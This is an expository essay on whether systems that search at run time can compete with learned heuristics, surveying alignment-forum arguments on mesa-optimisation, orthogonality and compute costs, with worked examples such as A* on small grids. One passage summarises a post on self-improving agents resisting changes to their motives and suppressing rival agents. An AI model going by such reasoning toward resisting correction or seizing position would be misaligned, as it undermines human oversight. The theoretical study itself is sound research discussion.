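# Whether systems that optimise each output directly can compete with learned heuristics in complex environments

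## What direct optimisation and learned heuristics are

A system can produce an output, such as a move in a game, a torque for a robot's joint or a reply to a question, in two broad ways. In direct optimisation, the system searches at run time by generating possible outputs, scoring them against an objective and returning one that scores well. In amortised optimisation, training has already fitted a function that turns inputs into good outputs, and the system only evaluates that function at run time. A learned heuristic is a rule, acquired through training or evolution, that takes little computation and gives a good output without comparing alternatives. A chess program that works through thousands of continuations before each move optimises directly, while a strong player who sees the right move at a glance relies on learned heuristics.

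Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend, disagree about how much of a highly capable system's behaviour could come from search. Some hold that search takes too much computation in environments as complicated as the real world, so capable systems will rely mostly on learned heuristics. Others expect general-purpose search to outperform heuristics as problems grow more varied. The question matters partly because of its implications for safety. Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, associates the older picture of advanced AI, a direct optimiser of unbounded power, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. Millidge argues that designers can control only the objective of such a system, whereas the choice of training data also matters for an amortised system.

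The alignment debate took its vocabulary from Millidge's post, but the terms are older. To amortise a cost means to spread it over many uses. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the computational sense to variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions that are too hard to compute exactly. Rui Shu coined the broader phrase "amortized optimization" in a 2017 blog post of the same name.

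### The two formulas

Write x for the input, y for an output and f(y; x) for the objective, with lower scores better. A direct optimiser solves the following problem afresh for every input:

y(x) = arg min over y of f(y; x)

"Arg min" means the y at which f is smallest. An amortised optimiser starts from a dataset D of inputs x paired with good outputs y, and from a family of functions g(x; φ), where φ stands for adjustable numbers such as the weights of a neural network. Training picks one setting of those numbers for the whole dataset:

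φ̂ = arg min over φ of the average, over all pairs (x, y) in D, of L(y, g(x; φ))

The loss L measures how far the function's output is from the known solution. After training, the system answers a new input x by computing g(x; φ̂). Direct optimisation minimises over outputs each time it makes a decision, whereas amortised optimisation minimises over a function's parameters during training.

Millidge defines direct and amortised optimisation for variational inference. His direct optimiser takes a single data point and picks the parameters θ that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an approximating distribution and the model's own. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. His amortised optimiser uses a dataset of points for which θ is already known to fit a function from data points to estimates of θ. The version above replaces θ with an arbitrary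 output, but the logic is the same.

Amos separates regression, where training pulls the function's outputs towards known solutions, from objective-based learning, where training adjusts φ so that g(x; φ) scores well on f, averaged over the inputs. Objective-based learning needs no solutions in advance, and many methods of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) work this way. In both cases, Amos calls a model "fully amortised" if it gives its answer without using f. The same objective can therefore be optimised directly or used to train a learned heuristic. For example, given a network that scores a language model's answers, a developer can have the model write a hundred answers to each question and return the best, which takes a hundred times the computation, or can use the scores in training so that the first answer tends to be a good one.

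Millidge also compares the two kinds of optimiser as computation grows without limit. A direct optimiser finds the best solution to the problem, while an amortised optimiser converges on the best description of its training data. If anything like the best solution is unlikely under that data, more computation will not help the amortised optimiser find it. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, whereas an amortised player would have to see millions of games. This contrast assumes a fixed dataset. If the extra computation produces new and better examples, the limit on the amortised system's performance also rises.

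### Policies, value functions, world models and tree search

A policy maps situations to actions, or to probabilities over actions. In an amortised system, the trained function is the policy. A searching system also has a policy, but computes it one situation at a time.

A value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation. In chess, it might estimate the probability of winning from a position, so a player can judge the position without playing the game out.

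A world model predicts what follows from an action. For chess, the programmer can use the rules as a perfect model. A robot's designers have to write an approximate model of the robot's body and surroundings, or let the robot learn one from experience.

Tree search combines the world model and the value function. It starts from the current situation, uses the world model to work out where each available action leads, and repeats this from each resulting situation. At some depth it stops and scores the situations it has reached with the value function. It then carries the scores back up the tree to choose the first action, assuming in a two-player game that the opponent will pick the replies that are worst for the searching player. Monte Carlo tree search, the variant that Millidge treats as the classic direct optimiser, samples the more promising branches instead of following every one.

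### What each method costs

A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. A program that searches every line four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, has to score 35⁴ final positions, or about 1.5 million. At eight moves ahead, the number exceeds two trillion. In Go, which has about 250 moves per position, searching four moves ahead means scoring 3.9 billion positions. A trained policy network gives its move after one evaluation.

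These figures overstate how much computation a competent search needs. Standard pruning skips lines that cannot affect the choice, and if the program examines the best moves first, pruning cuts the 1.5 million positions to a few thousand. Knowing which moves to examine first itself requires heuristics. A single evaluation of a large network may take far more computation than a crude count of the pieces on the board. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to train the network, which can be enormous.

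A simple rule brings training back in. Let T be the cost of training, s the cost of one search and h the cost of running the heuristic once. After N decisions the searching system has spent sN and the amortised system T + hN. At equal quality, then, training pays for itself once

N > T / (s − h)

If training takes 1 billion units of computation (T), and each decision takes 10,000 units by search (s) and 1 by the learned heuristic (h), the heuristic uses less computation in total after about 100,000 decisions. A controller that issues a hundred motor commands a second passes that threshold in under seventeen minutes, while a company planning a single factory never reaches it. A search algorithm that needed half as much computation would double the threshold, and if search needed no more computation than the heuristic, training would never save any.

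Amos measured the gap between s and h in a few cases. In one, a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a handful of numbers and reconstructs them, was trained on handwritten digits. Its encoder handled a batch of 1,024 inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds. A standard gradient-based optimiser took around 8 seconds to solve the batch from scratch to the same quality, and Amos puts the speed-up at about 25,000 times. For a simulated humanoid with 17 joint torques to set, a learned policy ran about 1,000 times faster than optimising a learned value estimate for each state, and about 700 times faster than optimising a three-step plan. These ratios don't measure T. Amos notes that the gradient-based optimiser in the planning test was only a reasonable baseline, so a specialised planner might well narrow the gap.

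The rule holds only at equal quality, which learned functions do not always reach. The paper *Amortized Variational Inference* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for one shared inference function to reach the optimum that fitting each case separately would reach, and some models fail these conditions. Amos writes that amortised methods typically cannot match the accuracy of standard solvers, and that learning the function often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have. Amortised methods succeed where the range of inputs is narrow, the best output changes smoothly and predictably with the input, and whoever uses the answer can tolerate some error.

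The threshold can also account for the heuristic's worse outputs. If they do damage worth c units per decision, the threshold becomes T / (s − h − c). With the numbers above and c at 9,000, it rises from 100,000 decisions to about a million, and once c reaches s − h, the training is never worthwhile. The correction can also lower the threshold, because a system that must answer within milliseconds may only have time for a search so shallow that it does worse than the heuristic.

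### Rich environments

The dispute is about environments usually called rich, since nobody in it doubts that search works in tic-tac-toe. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (DragonGod, 2023), a summary of Millidge's post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes rich environments from simple ones. Simple environments, such as tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, are narrow, deterministic and discrete, and everything relevant is visible. Rich environments, such as the real world, have many dimensions, continuous quantities, chance, large numbers of states and actions, and hidden information.

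Most of these features directly increase the size of a search. More actions mean more branches at each step, and chance multiplies those branches. If a die roll with six outcomes preceded every chess move, looking four moves ahead would mean 210⁴ final positions, about 1.9 billion instead of 1.5 million. With hidden information, the planner must consider every state consistent with its observations, which Millidge describes as vastly more taxing than planning from a known state. Long delays between an action and its consequences also enlarge the search, because the planner has to look further ahead and the number of final positions grows exponentially with depth.

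Continuous actions are a less clear-cut obstacle. Millidge writes that tree search cannot really handle them and that no really good planning algorithm for them exists yet. In a footnote, though, Millidge suspects that researchers just haven't found the right method and that the problem is harder only by a constant factor. Engineers already optimise continuous controls by following gradients or by sampling, as in the baselines Amos used.

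An environment can be large without being rich. Go has more positions than any computer could enumerate, but DragonGod classes it as simple, presumably because its rules are exact and its board is fully visible. A program's success at Go therefore shows that search can cope with a huge space of possibilities, but not how the same program would fare with a model of the world that is wrong in places.

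### Total and partial optimisation

In *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* (2023), DragonGod calls optimisation total when a system chooses every output for its expected effect on one fixed set of final goals. A total optimiser that aimed to maximise the number of lives saved would eat, sleep and play only because doing so was, at that moment, the most tractable way to raise the expected number. A partial optimiser, even one that searches well, uses search only for particular tasks, such as solving a puzzle, and relies on heuristics for most of its behaviour. Those heuristics may also choose which tasks it uses search for.

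In *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World*, DragonGod gives the example of planning a trip from London to Edinburgh. The traveller compares trains and prices and chooses the best combination, which is clearly search. But the trip doesn't serve a lifelong objective, and the traveller doesn't search over ways to hold a cup of tea on the train. DragonGod thinks that any feasible intelligent system in the real world will work this way. This is a stronger claim than that search takes a lot of computation, because it also implies that no single goal governs the searches that do take place.

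### Behaviour that looks optimised

Whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, which its behaviour alone doesn't establish. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through a space of outputs, plans or similar elements for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm, and the search for a design that worked was done by a person. Similarly, evolution or gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights to reduce its loss) can produce a system whose behaviour serves some end without any internal search. Hubinger and colleagues call a network a mesa-optimiser if training has produced one that does carry out such a search.

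DragonGod also uses "optimise" in a looser, behavioural sense, in which a system optimises if it steers towards improbable states that are extreme on some objective. The objective has to be non-trivial and short to state. Otherwise everything would qualify, since a rock perfectly maximises the objective of doing whatever a rock does.

The mechanistic definition also has trouble with borderline cases. One reply to *Some Nuance* observes that anyone can redescribe a mapping from inputs to outputs as a search for the minimum of some internal energy function, without changing the mapping. Such a description therefore proves little, and the definition must require that the system actually evaluate candidates. Even then, some ordinary programs are hard to classify. A game-playing agent may run a value network on each available action and take the one with the highest score, with no lookahead. DragonGod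 counts this as optimising the learned value function, though not the reward that the function estimates. That seems right, but the search is minimal, and DragonGod elsewhere suggests treating direct and amortised optimisation as two ends of a spectrum.

The difference between a direct optimiser and a learned policy matters most when conditions change. The two may behave almost identically on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones the optimiser still searches for outputs that score well on its objective, while the policy's outputs depend on how its fitted function happens to extend beyond its data.

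### Three questions about competing

Whether direct optimisation "can compete" is really three questions, and people who argue about it often answer different ones:

- Can a pure direct optimiser, with no learned shortcuts, compete?
- Can a system that relies mainly on search compete, if learned components suggest candidates and estimate their value?
- Does adding search to a system of learned heuristics make it better?

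Direct optimisation and learned heuristics are easy to conflate, as an exchange in the comments on DragonGod's summary shows. A commenter objected that humans are good at direct optimisation when they want to be, and that engineers can build systems that behave even more like direct optimisers. The commenter's example was MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans its moves with a learned world model. DragonGod answered that humans are not pure direct optimisers. Both points are correct, but the reply barely addresses the objection. MuZero is good evidence that a system can rely heavily on search and do well, at least in games, and the fact that humans mix their methods doesn't weaken that evidence. MuZero is not evidence for pure search, though, because trained networks supply its model, its candidate moves and its value estimates.

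The claim that adding search helps is by far the easiest to support. A system could perform better by using a planner for one decision in a thousand and heuristics for the rest. Relying "mainly" on search is harder to define. It could mean that search picks most of the outputs, that search uses most of the run-time compute (the computation spent on producing each output, as opposed to training), or that performance collapses when search is turned off. A system can meet one of these criteria but not another. For example, a few long searches might use nearly all of the run-time compute but determine very few of the outputs.

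A claim that one system can compete with another must also specify a compute budget. In the worked example above, where quality is equal, the heuristic uses 10,000 times less compute per decision, but the system that searches uses less in total for the first 100,000 decisions because the heuristic has to be trained first.

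## The case that learned heuristics win in complex environments

Any system that acts in the world has limited time and computation for each output. In a rich environment, according to those who favour learned heuristics, search is usually a poor way to spend them. DragonGod, Millidge and a third writer, Ivan Vendrov, argued for different parts of this view in blog posts of 2022 and 2023. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

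1. A system must produce each output within a limited budget of time and computation.
2. In a rich environment, working out which output best serves an objective takes far more computation than any such budget allows.
3. The cost comes from the complexity of the problem itself, so better algorithms will not remove it.
4. Within a fixed budget, whatever a system spends on comparing candidates is unavailable for making a better output in the first place.
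5. A planner that accepts any goal has to keep information and forgo shortcuts, and a policy specialised for one goal avoids both costs.
6. Evolution, gradient descent and engineers with computing bills all favour systems that perform well for the computation they use.

Conclusion: capable systems in rich environments will run mostly on learned heuristics and will search only for particular tasks.

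### Intractability

In *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, DragonGod (a master's student in theoretical computer science, according to their LessWrong profile) makes the boldest claim, that total optimisation in the real world is so intractable that the laws of physics forbid it. DragonGod allows that it is more tractable, to varying degrees, in tic-tac-toe, chess and Go.

*Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* adds that the limits of direct optimisation in rich environments "seem complexity theoretic", meaning that they come from how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. Where that growth is exponential, faster hardware helps very little. In an exhaustive search with 35 actions at every step, a computer 35 times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. DragonGod concludes in the post that better algorithms won't fix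 the problem either, but offers no proof. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortized Optimization*, Millidge only suspects that inference in unbounded domains is hard for reasons of this kind. Neither post relies on the existing theorems about planning.

Even if no system can find the best output, it also doesn't follow that search loses to heuristics. Nobody has computed perfect play in chess, but programs that search imperfectly beat every human. To show that heuristics win, DragonGod needs the claim that in rich environments, a unit of computation improves the output less when used for search than when used to develop a better heuristic.

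A considerable strength of DragonGod's argument is that it applies whatever goal a system has. Suppose training rewards a robot for each parcel it delivers, and the robot ends up with exactly that goal. It still has to place its feet many times a minute, and it cannot work out how each step will affect the number of parcels it delivers this year. If it tried, it would deliver fewer parcels. So as long as its computation is limited, even a system whose goal is exactly the metric that training selected for would do most things by heuristic, including walking with a learned gait.

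DragonGod doesn't expect systems to acquire the metric as their goal. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) describes intelligent systems as executing computations that correlated with good performance in the past. DragonGod's evidence is that fear, play and friendship helped the ancestors of today's mammals to reproduce, yet mammals seem to value these things for their own sake. DragonGod labels the post low-confidence speculation, but the argument about how much computation direct optimisation needs doesn't depend on the post being right.

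### Vendrov's fixed budget

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) comes closer to the comparison DragonGod needs. Vendrov was responding to an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training has some tendency to produce mesa-optimisers. They reasoned that training tends to favour simple algorithms, and that a search procedure plus an objective is a highly compressed version of the complicated policy it produces.

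Vendrov objects that a short program can take an enormous amount of computation. His extreme example is bogosort, probably the shortest sorting program, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. Sorting ten different items this way takes 3.6 million shuffles on average, while an ordinary method needs a few dozen comparisons. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent works under a different constraint, since it adjusts the weights of a network whose size the designers have already fixed, and it looks for the best approximate solution that fits in that network. Vendrov's illustrative network performs at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

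Now suppose this network compared 100 candidate outputs in parallel. Each candidate would get 1 million operations per step and 1 kilobyte of memory. Looking ahead would also use up sequential steps. If predicting the result of one action takes five steps, the network can look at most ten actions ahead, and doing so leaves no steps for anything else. A policy that compares nothing can use the whole network to produce a single output, so search does better only if the best of 100 candidates, each judged by a hundredth of the network, beats that output.

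That division is too harsh, because a system can interpret the situation once for all the candidates. But the trade-off remains even as networks grow, because a larger budget also helps the policy.

One crux is whether gradient descent favours short programs strongly enough to make up for the computation needed to run them. A commenter argued that it does, because simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find one. Vendrov replied that training favours functions with a small norm, roughly those that do not vary wildly, which is not the same as favouring short descriptions. His counterexample is a model that consists of a single N-by-N matrix. Matrices simple enough to describe more briefly than by listing all N² entries make up a vanishing share of the possibilities. This shows that a bias towards short descriptions is not automatic, but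 a deep network is very different from a single matrix, and the commenter's claim could still hold for deep networks.

Vendrov's conclusion is fairly modest. He says that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent selects for in realistic environments, only that they are much less likely to involve search than people commonly believe. When another commenter suggested that networks would learn a great many heuristics and then a more efficient search that used them, Vendrov agreed that this may already happen. For him search is a matter of degree: the more candidates a process evaluates, the more search-like it is. (John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who disputes the conclusion, uses the word for general problem-solving of any kind.)

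The argument also covers only what happens inside the fixed computation. It doesn't count against running a trained network inside an external search loop, or letting the network write down intermediate results and run again.

### Where Vendrov expects search anyway

Vendrov allows that gradient descent might select for control processes, even elaborate hierarchical ones. A thermostat, for example, compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference, without generating alternatives. Vendrov also allows that a trained network could represent the outcome it steers towards and behave in a thoroughly goal-directed way. The absence of search is therefore only limited comfort to anyone worried about AI systems that pursue goals, and Vendrov notes that sufficiently capable control processes could be lethal too.

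He also expects search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes randomly generated each time. Rules of thumb about where exits tend to be won't help, so a policy gains little or nothing by not searching, and any bias towards simple programs can be enough to favour search. How much this exception matters depends on how many real problems resemble random mazes. Walking does not, but a new engineering problem might, at least where past solutions give no guidance.

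The remaining exception is selection through a narrow genome. The human genome has roughly 3 billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution therefore had to favour compact descriptions, and a compact description of intelligent behaviour may well include search. Neural networks don't face this bottleneck because they have more parameters than they need. Vendrov thinks future training methods might introduce one, for instance if developers spread training over many machines with little bandwidth between them.

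If the genome explains why humans search, then human planning is weak evidence about what gradient descent will produce. One commenter doubted this because search seems central to what humans can do, and Vendrov had not described an algorithm nearly as capable without it. Vendrov answered that humans owe their success mainly to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge across generations. He also cited AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the very complex strategy game StarCraft II, which probably doesn't weigh many possibilities before it acts. He called its play superhuman, which overstates DeepMind's reported rank above 99.8% of active players, but the example still fits his point about search. His point about culture is weaker, because some of the knowledge passed down presumably came from people who compared alternatives.

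### The price of accepting any goal

Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) looks at a different drawback. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. Millidge does not dispute that claim. The LessWrong version distinguishes between designers being able to build a system for any goal (orthogonality in design) and one system being able to switch between arbitrary goals while it operates (orthogonality at run time). The word "expensive" in the title applies only to orthogonality at run time.

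The clearest example of run-time orthogonality is a planner with three separate parts: a world model that predicts consequences, a reward function that ranks them, and a search procedure that finds the plan with the best predicted consequences. Replacing the reward function makes the same planner pursue a new goal. A policy has no separate reward function to replace, because training has mixed the goal into its weights, and a policy that learned to do well on one reward function may do very badly on another.

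Millidge says people build inflexible systems because they are much more efficient. A warehouse robot with one job can ignore everything that does not affect that job. If parcel colours never affected its reward, its training may have discarded information about colour, and the robot could not then recover it if its owner later wanted parcels sorted by colour. A planner ready for any goal would have to learn about colour and everything else a goal might involve. It also could not adapt its algorithm to the structure of one task, or store answers for situations that recur only in that task.

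Whether the flexibility of direct optimisation is worth the extra computation depends on how often the goal changes. In the earlier worked example, training took 1 billion units and each search took 10,000, so training used less in total only after about 100,000 decisions. If every new goal requires training from scratch, that threshold applies to each goal separately. A system whose goal changed every 1,000 decisions would use 10 million units per goal on search, or a billion on retraining. Millidge accordingly limits the case for specialisation to agents that will face one task or a small range of similar ones.

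Millidge bases the general principle on the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no algorithm outperforms any other on average across all possible problems. The theorem supports the argument less than it seems to, because most of those problems have no structure, whereas people's actual goals overlap a great deal. Nearly all of these goals require some knowledge of physics, money and other people, so a system might sacrifice far less performance to serve many of them than it would to serve every conceivable goal. Millidge accepts that everything depends on how steeply performance falls as generality rises, over the range of abilities that advanced AI might have, but does not measure this.

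One reader commented that large models trained on human text can pursue almost any goal a person might plausibly have, because the goal is part of the input. Training has amortised over goals as well as situations. Such a model is flexible without being a planner with separate parts, so direct optimisation does not necessarily have an advantage even in environments that favour flexibility.

### Selection against simple goals

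*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, disputes the idea that a highly intelligent, self-improving agent would stay devoted to a simple goal that arose in training, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The agent would have to preserve its concept of a paperclip through every revision of its understanding of physics, resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that don't have the same burden. The post calls this burden a compute penalty and predicts that competition will favour agents that value intelligence and open options for their own sake.

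An earlier post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, also held that an AI that did not waste resources on making paperclips would displace its rivals. The 2026 post adds a list of findings that would count against this idea, such as capable models keeping their literal training targets even as their picture of the world changes. It also addresses the strongest objection, that an agent with a foolish goal needs to win only once if it can then suppress all competition. The post replies that holding such a position for ever would take a great deal of intelligence, which is true but does not show that the goal would change.

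The post adds little to the dispute about search. It doesn't estimate the penalty, and the penalty applies to certain goals rather than to a method of choosing outputs. An agent that valued intelligence above everything could still choose every action by planning.

A reader observed in the comments that ants do extremely well because they are finely tuned to their surroundings, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete a few very clever ones. The author replied that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants can adapt. Both may be right, in which case specialised behaviour that takes little computation has the advantage for as long as its environment stays stable.

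### Humans, MuZero and simpler domains

In the comments on DragonGod's summary, the reader who cited humans and MuZero as capable direct optimisers was disputing the claim that better algorithms won't help. DragonGod replied, in part, that people use abstractions to simplify a problem, or translate it into a simpler domain where direct optimisation is easier.

A traveller planning a trip to Edinburgh compares a few trains and ignores almost everything else that might happen on the way. MuZero plans in a similar way. Its learned model predicts only what the planner uses, such as rewards and the value of a position, rather than reproducing the whole screen of a video game.

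The reply explains how people can plan in a world where full optimisation is intractable, but it weakens the original claim. If a good abstraction can turn a rich problem into a simple one, then a better method of finding abstractions is an algorithmic advance that would make search practical in rich environments. Searching over the problem in all its detail remains impractical. Heuristics still have a large role, because a system has to find the abstraction without searching through every possible one, and the best plan for the simplified problem may be a bad plan for the real one.

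In a discussion under *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, DragonGod argued that people can program maximisers of a fixed goal in simplified virtual environments but do not know how to design a sophisticated one, because capable systems only come out of processes like training. *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?* (2023) gives the example that, as far as DragonGod knows, nobody can write by hand an algorithm that recognises images as accurately as AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. A commenter answered that one can always wrap a mind in a loop that evaluates plans, and that this would be somewhat inefficient at first but would improve with enough determination. The commenter seems right that this is possible, since designers would have to write only the loop and could train everything inside it. But such a system relies on learned components throughout, so it is not pure search, and DragonGod's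 point about computational demands still applies to every pass through the loop.

### What the view concedes

If the argument succeeds, it rules out systems that choose all their outputs by direct optimisation, but not systems that use search for particular tasks. In *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World*, DragonGod is tentative even about how much systems rely on heuristics when they are not searching, and puts the word "most" in brackets with a question mark. Millidge expects a hybrid that is mainly amortised, but is "still highly uncertain" about that.

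One commenter on *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* first suggested that the real disagreement was over self-improvement, since researchers in the older tradition expect a system to eventually replace its heuristics with real-time optimisation. After a discussion with DragonGod, the commenter agreed that explicit thought is slow and that powerful AI systems would use heuristics for most decisions, but still expected them to use explicit thought in novel situations and to revise their heuristics.

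Search then produces only a small share of the outputs, but it may still determine much of what follows. For example, someone who spends a week comparing job offers and the next ten years mostly following habits chooses almost none of their actions by search, but that week's search determines which city they live in, who they work with and which habits they need to form.

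## The case that general-purpose search wins as problems vary

A system has to acquire a heuristic before the heuristic is needed. Evolution and gradient descent can only shape responses to kinds of situation that have already come up, so the more a system's problems vary, the more responses it has to learn in advance. People who expect search to win start from this difficulty, and they also think competent search takes far less computation than its critics assume.

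### A short program in place of a long list

Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might produce a model that searches, the first being that problems vary. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search adds nothing. In chess or Go, most positions are new, and a learned heuristic has to work in all of them, while a search only has to find a good move in the current one. In a simple formal model in their paper, search becomes more attractive as the number of distinct situations grows.

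The second reason is compression, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with a maze. Suppose the way out passes 1,000 junctions with two choices at each. A list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits. A program that finds a path through any maze might take 400 characters, or 3,200 bits, so the list is shorter for one maze of this size. Lists for ten such mazes take 10,000 bits, while the program still takes 3,200 and can also solve new mazes. Hubinger and colleagues add that if training favours short descriptions strongly enough, training on a single long maze could produce a model that solves any maze.

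A searching model can also discover some features of its environment at run time. For example, if it can observe a maze, it doesn't have to store the position of every wall, so its weights need to encode less information.

The argument applies only to problems that differ in detail but share a structure. A classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from search, because noise has no structure to exploit. Hubinger and colleagues also accept that a penalty on running time would favour heuristics computed during training. Vendrov's fixed-size network amounts to a hard limit on running time, so both sides agree that varied problems favour search and limited running time favours heuristics. They disagree about which effect is stronger in practice.

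### Searching over constraints and subproblems

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argues that the critics picture the wrong algorithm, "babble and prune", which generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones. He agrees that this is hopelessly inefficient, but he doesn't think people plan this way. His example is Benito, who helps run LessWrong. Over a couple of years, Benito's jobs included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. He did most of his jobs only once, and did them decently, so he can't have had a practised routine for each.

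Wentworth illustrates the method with someone planning a trip to buy groceries. There are a dozen stores, so one will probably be close to wherever the shopper is. The shopper's calendar is tight, so they look for a free slot first, then pick a store near the appointments on either side of it. Frozen food has to go home quickly, which favours a slot at the end of the day.

If a shopper has 12 stores, 100 half-hour slots and 5 routes to each store to choose from, there are 6,000 complete plans. Choosing the slot, then the store, then the route means examining at most 117 options. The saving depends on considering the constraints in the right order. If only one store sold a particular ingredient, and it opened for an hour a week, a shopper who chose the slot first would probably have to start again.

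Search can also break a problem into smaller problems of the same kind. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a path-finding algorithm works out routes from Los Angeles to places in between, such as Sacramento. The same procedure can find each of these routes if it accepts any start and destination, a property Wentworth calls retargetability. He argues that training favours a search that takes its goal as an input, even in a system with only one final goal, because one reusable procedure is more compact than a separate one for each subproblem.

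A commenter, Leon Lang, asked whether this just moves the babbling to a lower level, since an app that lists the open stores still has to go through a database of stores. Wentworth replied that babble is fine for small problems and becomes hopeless only when there are many dimensions to search at once. Most of the work lies in reducing a big problem to small ones. This is a good answer to the objection that search always takes too much computation, provided that finding the reduction doesn't also take too much.

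### Heuristics from relaxed problems

Of the ways Wentworth gives for finding a heuristic, problem relaxation is the best understood. The planner ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution to guide its search on the full problem. In a maze, for example, the planner can ignore the walls. The shortest path is then a straight line, and its length is a rough estimate of the remaining distance.

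The following grid is small enough to count by hand. S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall. Each move goes one cell up, down, left or right.

```
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . # . .
. . . . S . # . G
. . . . . . # . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, repeatedly picks a cell and looks at its neighbours, which programmers call expanding the cell. It always picks the cell with the lowest value of

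f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the estimated number of moves still to go. On this grid, ignoring the walls makes h the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal. Taking walls away can never make the shortest path longer, so h never overestimates, and A* is still certain to find a shortest path.

The shortest path here takes 8 moves. With h set to zero everywhere, the algorithm spreads out evenly and expands all 41 other open cells before it reaches the goal. With the distance heuristic, it expands 12 if it breaks ties in favour of the cell with the lower h. If the goal moves to the top left corner, the search without a heuristic expands at least 32 cells, while A* with the distance heuristic expands 6. The second goal requires no retraining because the same formula gives h for any goal.

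The heuristic does worse when the constraint it ignores matters more:

```
. . . . . . . . .
. . # # # # # . .
. . . . S . # . G
. . # # # # # . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

The only way out is now to the left, away from the goal, and the shortest path takes 14 moves. The plain search expands 33 cells. A* expands between 17 and 19, depending on how it breaks the remaining ties, so it saves about half the work instead of 70%. In a maze made of one winding corridor, it would save nothing.

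In the maze, it is obvious which constraints to ignore. Lang pointed out that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction in general, because the planner must already have some idea of which constraints matter. Ignoring too few leaves a problem nearly as hard as the original, while ignoring too many yields a solution that gives little guidance. Relaxation does show that a system can generate heuristics for problems that are new to it, which is all Wentworth claims. Planning programs have relied on automatically generated heuristics for decades.

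Language models can also generate heuristics. In *LLM-Generated Heuristics for AI Planning*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) have a language model read a planning task written in ordinary code and write a heuristic for that particular task. Because this heuristic comes from a trained network, a general method of producing heuristics may itself be learned.

### One set of heuristics for many goals

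Wentworth also observes that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For someone with very little free time, "find a slot first" helps with planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday, but it would help much less if the same person had nothing to do all week. Similarly, straight-line distance is a decent heuristic for planning road trips between most pairs of cities.

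He offers two explanations. One is that problems in the same environment share constraints, such as the laws of physics, human laws and a limited supply of money, and the same few constraints tend to be binding whatever the goal. The other is that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities, with the remaining detail lost in noise. A planner who knows how to influence those quantities can use that knowledge for many ends.

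If this is right, it weakens Millidge's argument that flexibility takes a lot of resources. A planner that accepts any goal still needs more knowledge than a warehouse robot with one job, but it doesn't need a new set of heuristics each time the goal changes. It can also store solutions to recurring subproblems, such as getting to the airport. Wentworth classes this as a way of speeding up search, but in this report's terms it is a small piece of amortised optimisation, so the efficient search he describes already relies on answers worked out in advance.

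Thane Ruthenis, another alignment writer, added a point in the comments that Wentworth agreed was missing. Agents in the real world often face new situations, and some are fatal to an agent that gets them wrong. An agent can't learn a heuristic from a mistake that kills it, but selection can still act on the survivors, and it will favour whatever general abilities got them through. This creates a direct pressure towards general problem-solving that doesn't depend on a preference for short programs.

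### What Vendrov conceded

Vendrov replied to Wentworth that the existence of general-purpose heuristic generators was a strong argument for expecting training to select for something like A*, contrary to his own post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. He said the argument had changed his mind substantially, even allowing for the extra computation, and he added Wentworth's arguments to the post's caveats.

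Vendrov accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly to their own intermediate results. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, pass information once through a fixed stack of layers. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that if a search needs to call an evaluation function ten times in sequence, a transformer would have to learn the function separately in ten places and would lose most of the gain in compactness. This limit applies to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back uses the same weights on every pass, so Vendrov's exception for recurrent networks covers more of today's systems than it did in 2022.

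Vendrov still rejected the compression argument for the way developers train networks now. In Wentworth's version, if a policy needs only a few of a network's parameters, the others can take almost any value, so a large share of possible settings implement that policy and training is likely to find one of them. Vendrov answered that developers should then be able to shrink GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but that in practice performance fell dramatically after a reduction of about half.

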